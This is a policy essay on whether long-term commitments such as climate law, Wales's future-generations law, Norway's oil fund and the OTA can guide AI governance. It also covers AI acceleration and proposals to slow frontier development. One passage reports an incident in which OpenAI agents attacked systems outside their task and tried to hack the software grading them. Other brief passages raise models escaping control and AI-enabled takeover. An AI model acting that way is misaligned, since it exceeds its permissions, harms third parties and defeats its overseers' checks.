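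The results so far are good, but it is hard to say how much the Act contributed to them. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reports that the UK met its first three carbon budgets, is well on track to meet the fourth, and has halved its emissions since 1990. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply. Fankhauser and colleagues call the Act a major driver of that change, but their evidence comes mainly from 33 interviews with people involved in climate policy, and Fankhauser is a former member of the committee. European pollution rules and cheaper wind power also helped to close coal plants.

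Governments have been much less willing to take the committee's advice on what to do now. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined official replies to 592 of its recommendations from 2009 to 2020. Ministers accepted 23 per cent, and only 2 per cent in full. They were nearly five times more likely to accept a recommendation on adapting to climate change if the committee had made it before, which suggests that a permanent body can achieve something just by repeating itself. Written replies are an imperfect measure, since a minister may accept advice and do nothing, or act on it without saying so.

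The cross-party agreement that protected the Act is now breaking down. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) found that all the major parties used the committee's analysis in Parliament between 2008 and 2018. Yet every Conservative and Reform UK MP who voted on the latest carbon budget opposed it, though the Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The Lords let the budget through but also passed a motion regretting it, by 61 votes to 60.

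The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, accepts that climate change is real but blames the Act for higher energy bills and red tape (Wallace, 2025, *Tory leader pledges to scrap UK climate law*). Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who strengthened the target, called Badenoch's promise to repeal the Act a "catastrophic mistake" (Carbon Brief, *Badenoch backlash*). *Cop out?* (Paul, 2026) reports that the cost of living has pushed the environment down the list of priorities for voters and many politicians.

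A government with a majority could repeal the Act, possibly after the next election. It would have to do so openly, with a bill and a debate, whereas a minister can let an ordinary strategy lapse by not mentioning it again. In interviews for *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), people who knew the Act well disagreed about whether it gave enough protection against backsliding.

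### Speaking for the future in Wales and Finland

Wales has a broader and vaguer law, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. A Future Generations Commissioner, whom ministers appoint for seven years, advises these bodies and can formally review their work. After a review, a body must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way.

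The best-known case is a motorway around Newport, which the first commissioner opposed and the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister also said the road would cost too much, so the law may have mattered less than its supporters think.

In March 2026, the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, published *Fit for the Future?*, a review of the law's first ten years. It finds "mixed results", low public awareness and widespread complaints that the Act lacks "teeth". Most witnesses thought the commissioner was good value for money, though the committee admits that this is difficult to assess. The formal reviews worked well, but an accounting rule stopped the commissioner from saving money to pay for them. The committee wants the Senedd, rather than ministers, to appoint and fund the commissioner, and suggests letting the commissioner take public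 bodies to court.

Changes of government also delay the commissioner's work. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), the previous government had already responded to the commissioner's latest recommendations, but the new government would have to respond again by November. The next major report is due in 2029, a year before the election, so parties will have time to use it in their manifestos.

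Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which began as a temporary committee in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from across the parties. Once in each term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term questions, and the committee drafts the reply. The committee also studies new technologies and chooses many of its own topics.

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future rarely handles bills. Members of rival parties can discuss the 2040s fairly calmly because no vote depends on it, but other committees can ignore their conclusions. Political scientists who have studied the committee, such as Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, generally find that it has little direct influence on legislation. It may still affect how its members think when they later become ministers, but nobody has measured that.

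### Norway's oil money

Norway's commitment is the most successful of these, and it has the most money behind it. A 1990 law created a fund for the state's oil revenue. The central bank invests the fund abroad for the finance ministry, and the government can take money out only through a budget that parliament approves. Since 2001 the parties have also followed a guideline that, over time, governments should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this at 4 per cent a year, and since 2017 they have estimated it at 3 per cent.

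Norway's guideline for spending from its oil fund is a political agreement that has lasted through changes of government, though governments may spend more in a recession. The populist Progress Party had long wanted to spend more, but its leader was finance minister when the guideline rate fell to 3 per cent of the fund. By the end of 2024 the fund held about 20 trillion kroner, or about 3.5 million kroner for each Norwegian.

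The rule has not made governments frugal. Three per cent of the fund is 600 billion kroner now that it holds 20 trillion, ten times as much as when it held 2 trillion. The state now relies on the fund for roughly a fifth of its spending, so a long fall in share prices would be painful.

Saving was also easier in Norway than it would be elsewhere, because the money was new and nobody had to give up existing income. But a windfall alone doesn't keep a government saving. The Canadian province of Alberta began saving 30 per cent of its oil and gas revenue in 1976, halved the share in the 1980s and stopped in 1987.

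### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had a staff of experts, the Office of Technology Assessment, to tell it what new technologies might do. Congress created the office by law in 1972, and twelve members supervised it, half from each party and half from each chamber. By the 1990s it had around 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million. It produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

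The office had no power over anyone. It explained options and usually avoided recommending one. Its defenders credit its advice on computers for the Social Security Administration with saving several hundred million dollars. Critics complained that its reports took too long and sometimes arrived after the vote they were meant to inform, and that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans had also distrusted it since the 1980s, when it questioned President Reagan's plans for missile defence.

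Republicans won both chambers in 1994, promised smaller government and wanted to start with Congress itself. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. The law that created it is still in force, but the office has had no staff for more than thirty years. The law and the office's carefully balanced board did not stop Congress from closing it by cutting one line of the annual budget.

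Closing such an office is much easier than replacing it. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to revive the office, but the full House never voted on the bill and Congress did not provide the money. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a large team for science and technology. By then Congress had gone 24 years with much less expertise of its own, while the internet, social media and modern AI arrived. The British and German parliaments had set up similar offices by 1990 and have kept them, which suggests that the work was worth the modest cost, though nobody can show which laws would have been better with the office's advice.

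### AI policy after a change of government

AI policies have already proved easy to reverse. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 without a specific law establishing it, survived a change of president. Its director left soon afterwards, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. But it kept testing models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both parties could see the value of knowing what a foreign model can do, and that probably protected the centre better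 than keeping its original name would have.

Britain lost time on a supercomputer after a change of government. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying that its predecessor had never set aside the money. These included an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which had already spent £31 million on a building for it. Ten months later the government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer there.

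### Law, money and review dates

| Body | Legal basis | Who controls the money | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | Act of Parliament | Ministers | Ministers answer its reports and explain why they depart from its carbon budgets |
| Welsh commissioner | Act of the Welsh parliament | Ministers | Public bodies follow recommendations or justify not doing so |
| Finnish Committee for the Future | Parliament's own rules | Parliament | The government reports on the future once a term |
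| Norwegian oil fund | Act of parliament and an agreed guideline | Parliament approves withdrawals | Governments spend only the expected return, on average |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress | Congress, every year | Nothing |
| US AI Safety Institute | Decision by a government department | Congress, every year | Nothing; companies cooperated by choice |

A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order because a legislature has to vote to repeal it. Britain's AI Security Institute has no basis in statute, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament. Agreements between parties can also make a commitment last. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* notes that Denmark relied more on such agreements, as Norway does for its fund. They work best where governments are usually coalitions and today's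 opposition expects to share power soon.

Independence depends heavily on who pays. Fankhauser and colleagues wanted the Climate Change Committee's budget to be independent of the government, because a ministry can quietly weaken a critic by giving it less money or being slow to appoint its members. The Senedd's committee reached the same conclusion about Wales. A body could instead live on an endowment, as many universities do. To pay for the AI Security Institute's £66 million a year at Norway's rate of 3 per cent, a government would need

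£66 million ÷ 0.03 = £2.2 billion.

Few finance ministers would agree to that. A fee on large AI companies is more realistic, and Britain's financial regulator already gets its budget from the firms it supervises. The law would have to set the fee, so that a company unhappy with its test results could not pay less. It would also have to raise the fee with inflation, which Finland failed to do with its stockpile fee. Five-year budgets would be a cheaper improvement, and each should run past the next election.

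Supporters outside government matter as well. The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after they passed. Congress brought back many of the tax breaks it had removed in 1986, but airline deregulation lasted, partly because it abolished the old regulator and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. The Office of Technology Assessment had admirers, but few people depended on it for their living. An AI institute that gives hospitals and small firms free warnings and tools would have more defenders than one that only writes reports for ministers.

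AI also has no single unit, like the tonne of carbon dioxide, that everyone can use to see whether the country is on course. A government could count losses from AI-enabled fraud and set five-year limits on them, but those limits would not measure the risk of a frontier model escaping its developer's control. An AI law modelled on the Climate Change Act would need several targets and a committee with the authority to propose new ones.

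### Should today's voters bind tomorrow's?

Some people think that no government should bind its successors. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not limit what later generations do with it. He calculated from mortality tables that every law should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. Under that rule, the Climate Change Act would lapse in 2027. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements that the living should help pay for, and that nobody could rely on laws that kept expiring.

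Long commitments can also preserve mistakes. In 2009 Germany put a strict limit on government borrowing into its constitution, which restricted later voters, and many economists later blamed the limit for years of neglected railways and bridges. By March 2025 the leading parties wanted to relax it for defence and infrastructure. They feared they would not have the necessary two-thirds majority in the newly elected parliament, so they used the outgoing one to make the change, which also restricted the voters who had just elected its replacement.

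The risk of lock-in is greater for AI because people know less about how it will develop. If Parliament had written detailed AI rules in 2014, those rules would not have covered chatbots. Avoiding lock-in is one reason NESC wants governments to keep checking their AI policies against the evidence.

Supporters of these institutions reply that a duty to report and review binds a government much less than a fixed policy does. A law could require a government to publish figures on harm from AI every year, answer an independent committee within four months, and hold a vote every five years on whether the targets still make sense. A later government could still change any policy if it gave its reasons. This answers most of the democratic objection, and voters might gain some control because they would know what their government had dropped.

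The reply works less well for carbon budgets, which set actual limits and have led courts to reject ministers' plans. Less binding duties also give less protection, because a government that is not embarrassed by a bad report can publish it and carry on, and officials can produce the required documents without changing anything. Mick Antoniw, a former Welsh minister, warned that the Welsh law could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reports. Firm rules therefore make sense for the few things that would be very hard to undo, such as selling the only national store of health records, with duties to report and review for the rest.

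Countries can make these commitments without a theory of what the living owe to people not yet born. The Welsh law requires only that public bodies avoid leaving later generations less able to look after themselves, and under Norway's guideline each government should leave the fund's real value roughly intact. Many of the people who benefit are already alive but too young to vote. The next carbon budget to come before Parliament will cover 2043 to 2047, when a child who started school in 2026 will be in her twenties.

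## Can a project of decades keep up with AI?

A parliament can set a carbon budget for 2043 because a tonne of carbon dioxide will do much the same damage then as it does now. But nobody can describe the AI of 2043, and some people doubt that a government can usefully plan even for the AI of 2030. They argue that because AI models now help build their successors, each better model could speed up the research that produces the next. A regulator or school reform that needs 20 years to mature would then be ready long after the events it was meant to address.

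Some invented figures show how wide the gap could get. If AI research ran at twice its old pace this year, and the pace doubled again every year, a five-year plan would have to cope with

2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years

of progress at the old pace. Courts, councils and teachers would still have had only five years to prepare.

Reforms that come late can often still help. Congress took two-thirds of a century to act on road safety, and its laws probably still saved many lives. But if a powerful AI model escaped its developer's control, or a small group used one to take over a government, there might be no working parliament left to finish the reforms. A project of decades could even do harm if it drew money and talented people away from preventing such a disaster in the few years when that was possible.

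Dario Amodei made a milder version of the argument in June 2026, comparing lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. His own proposals also changed quickly. He backed transparency laws in 2025, asked for binding tests in June 2026, and by September wanted developers to slow down, so even a parliament that had passed his June plan immediately would have been behind his thinking within three months.

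### Is AI speeding up?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

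Anthropic has reported that each of its engineers was contributing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. But its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the number of lines and not their quality.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released on 22 November, gives the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of three means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and researchers measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

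*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14 per cent a year since.

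That sounds like the start of the runaway process, but the data cover only 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, suggests a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and released two years of ordinary human research at once. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since looked into why two indexes of model capabilities show no such break. Its tentative answer is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

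Results also depend on the test. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three around the time developers began to train models to reason at length. The fourth, which gave models five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

AI progress has probably sped up, and AI itself is probably part of the reason. But one doubling of the pace is far from a doubling every year. Money could also become a limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's annualized spending on computing has reached nearly $40 billion and is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it to about $2.5 trillion, more than a third of what the US federal government spent in 2025.

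Falling costs could matter as much to institutions as faster research, because they determine who can afford a capability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $100,000 of computing today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $590 in two. But the rate varies widely, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. Costs fall for defenders as well as attackers, but defenders benefit only if they have somebody who can use the tools.

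### Why the effects may still be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an enormous speed-up in research would take decades to transform the economy. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their adoption by individual firms and their diffusion through society. Invention can happen very quickly, but the later stages move only as fast as people and organisations can change, as they did with electric motors.

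A tool from the health software company Epic was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it used information that would not exist when a warning was needed. Testing on a computer can't reveal every such mistake. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads.

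Widespread use can also be shallow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That figure is old, and AI agents now do much more without supervision. A company founded around AI also has no old routines to replace. AI developers are the clearest exception, because they have already reorganised their work around their own models.

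In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to found a research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place attitudes on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously, and the horizontal axis shows whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. Their example is medicine:

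| | Obstacles discounted | Obstacles taken seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's potential taken seriously** | Superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases | AI may find many new drugs, so how can trials become faster? |
| **AI's potential discounted** | – | Trials take years, so AI will not change much |

Kapoor and colleagues call the top-left position technological determinism. Many heads of AI companies hold it, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they expect nothing else to work. People at the bottom right know the obstacles well but tend to treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right, where a whole-of-society approach also belongs.

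The chart is useful for sorting arguments, though its inventors place their own view in the most attractive corner. It also treats the two questions as separate when they may not be. For example, AI that can simulate part of a drug trial removes some of the obstacle as well as finding the drug.

Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improving AI seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is compatible with METR's findings, which mostly concern tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly, which is wise because results from last summer's models may not hold for later ones.

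In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. This is an important exception to their argument. A criminal can download an agent on Friday and use it on Saturday, but the hospital he attacks needs a budget, a supplier and trained staff before it can defend itself with the same technology. Slow organisational change is therefore a reason to worry about security, even though it is reassuring about sudden mass unemployment.

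### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, popularised the idea of the adaptation buffer, the time society has before a new capability becomes widely available. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

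In this invented timeline, a model learns to find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software without help:

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A developer's newest model gains the ability |
| 2 | Outside testers discover it and warn the government |
| 3 | Hospitals begin to fix their systems |
| 7 | An open-weight model gains the same ability |
| 12 | Hospitals finish their repairs |

Hospitals use only four months of the seven-month buffer, and criminals have the tool for five months before the repairs are complete. Earlier and faster repairs could eliminate this period of danger without a longer buffer. If testers found the ability at once and hospitals started in month 1, the period would shrink to three months. If hospitals also had an up-to-date list of their software, and could therefore finish in six months instead of nine, it would disappear.

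A lag of seven months is realistic for cyber capabilities, since the UK's AI Security Institute recently put two open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. Attackers may not have to wait long for models that run on cheap hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

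Theft of a model's weights can end a buffer overnight. Cheaper training also shortens it, as does training a model on the answers of a better one. Strong security lengthens the buffer, and so does delaying the release of a finished model, as long as defenders can use it in the meantime. A secret delay helps less because the buffer starts when the model gains the ability. If a developer tells nobody for six months, hospitals have six fewer months to prepare.

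Faster AI progress could affect buffers in two ways. If open-weight models trail the frontier by a constant six months, each buffer stays the same length, but hospitals have more new dangers to deal with each year. If they trail by a fixed amount of capability instead, the buffer shrinks. With a gap of 10 points on some scale, a frontier that advances 20 points a year leaves six months to prepare, and one that advances 40 leaves three.

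### Urgent defences first

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences. They would start with AI-assisted searches for flaws in poorly defended systems and payments to outsiders who report flaws. Toner's argument supports the same conclusion. Slower reforms would go on at the same time, because starting a law school or an apprenticeship scheme five years late also delays its first graduates by five years.

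The autumn's cyberattacks support this order of work, since Britain's cyber officials thought standard precautions would have stopped nearly all of them. Slow institutions also don't necessarily arrive too late, because a project of decades can do good before it is finished. American high schools, for example, produced graduates every year during the thirty years they took to spread.

Urgent work tends to crowd out slow reforms. If a new emergency arrives every few months, a minister can always justify postponing teacher training. A legislature could protect these reforms by reserving part of the budget for them, though ministers would be tempted to spend it on emergencies. Urgent measures such as backups and software updates also offer limited protection against a highly capable model that its developer cannot control.

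### Faster institutions

Institutions could use AI to speed themselves up. In his June essay, Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some tests on animals and patients, so that they can switch as soon as the methods work. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know what hinders testing drugs in computer simulations. Weyl and colleagues want faster institutions in general.

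How much time AI saves depends on which steps are slow. Suppose approving a medical treatment takes eight years, with two spent on paperwork and six on waiting to see what happens to patients. AI that did the paperwork ten times faster would shorten the total to 6.2 years, a reduction of less than a quarter. To do much better, regulators would have to replace some of the waiting with simulation, and they could trust the simulations only after comparing many of them with results from real patients. Courts and parliaments have a similar problem, because people need time to hear each other's arguments and make up their minds.

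Some institutions can nevertheless change quickly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026 the public list for the 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. The organisers explain in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They therefore adopted experimental rules for 2027:

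- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video requirement is clever because it tests whether the author understands the paper without relying on unreliable detection of AI-written text. But watching 1,665 videos would take almost 140 hours, even at five minutes each. Reviewers who can see the names may also favour famous authors. It is too early to know whether the rules will improve the conference, and submissions doubled despite the limit.

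STOC could move quickly because one committee sets the rules, it can change them with each new edition of the conference, and a bad rule keeps a few researchers from publishing a paper. A criminal court that tried a similar experiment could wrongly imprison someone. But many public bodies are more like STOC than a criminal court. A research funder or a council's planning office could try new rules for a year, let them expire unless somebody renews them, and publish the results.

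AI could speed up decisions without improving the checks on them. Officials often approve what software recommends. A tax office that can open ten times as many investigations also needs an appeals system that can hear ten times as many complaints, or people will wait longer to have theirs heard.

### Slower AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on developers to slow improvements in capability so that safety work can catch up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Slowing down would also give the public more time to debate how to use the technology.

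Amodei changed his mind because of the acceleration since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet. He sees unpublished models, and outsiders have little means of checking his forecast.

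His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to allow. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, though it would be hard to verify.

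Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when the chief executive of Anthropic, their competitor, proposed slowing the commercial AI race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement signed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. The signatories warn that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive made the proposal.

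Developers would also need something to measure, and OpenAI's Pachocki suggests pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's figures, but points out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success.

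A limit on loss would leave a large gap, because a model can become more capable while its loss stays roughly the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A developer that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. It could also use the delay to find better training methods, then leap ahead when the limit rose.

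Slowing only the leaders could also leave less warning of dangerous capabilities. Suppose the leading company would gain one in January 2028 and an open-weight developer would match it in July. If the leader waits until June and the open-weight developer doesn't slow down, criminals still get the capability in July, but everyone else has had one month to study it instead of six. The outcome is better if the open-weight developer depends on copying the leader, because then both are delayed. A slowdown helps most when it covers nearly everyone, but that is very hard to arrange.

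### The first year, five years and twenty-five years

Governments can act before they know how fast AI will progress, because some steps are worth taking whether progress is fast or slow. Other steps make sense only in one of those cases.

| | Mainly if progress is fast | Mainly if progress is slow | In both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | Make developers report dangerous abilities in unreleased models; decide who may order emergency measures | Plan long trials of AI in schools and retraining | Fix exposed systems; keep offline backups; delay large first-time transfers; start counting harm from AI |
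| First five years | Start income support that a fall in employment triggers; seek international limits on frontier models | Expand the school and training programmes that worked | Give a testing body its own income; make incident reporting routine; sign up second suppliers |
| First twenty-five years | Keep legal and practical control over the most powerful systems | Rebuild professions, courses and workplaces around AI | Review AI laws on fixed dates; keep enough people who can run essential services by hand |

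Suppose a programme of hospital backups costs £1 billion and prevents £8 billion of damage if AI moves fast, or £2 billion if it moves slowly. Ministers can approve it without knowing which will happen. A detailed 20-year training plan for accountants might also cost £1 billion, but bring £3 billion in benefits if progress is slow and nothing if AI soon does the work. The plan is worth the money only if the chance of slow progress is more than one in three. A government that is unsure could pay for the first three years and decide on the rest later.

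The last row of the table is deliberately short of detail. A country can reasonably decide now that in 2051 it will want courts, elections and the ability to switch off a dangerous system, but it has no good reason to choose now the software its tax office will use then, or to sign a contract that would make it expensive to change.

Governments should also decide in advance what would make them change course. Lorica plans to watch how much of the work of building new models is done by AI in 2027, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. The lag between closed and open-weight models would also be worth tracking. If open-weight models were less than three months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, for example, the health service could move staff from new digital projects to repairs until hospitals had caught up.
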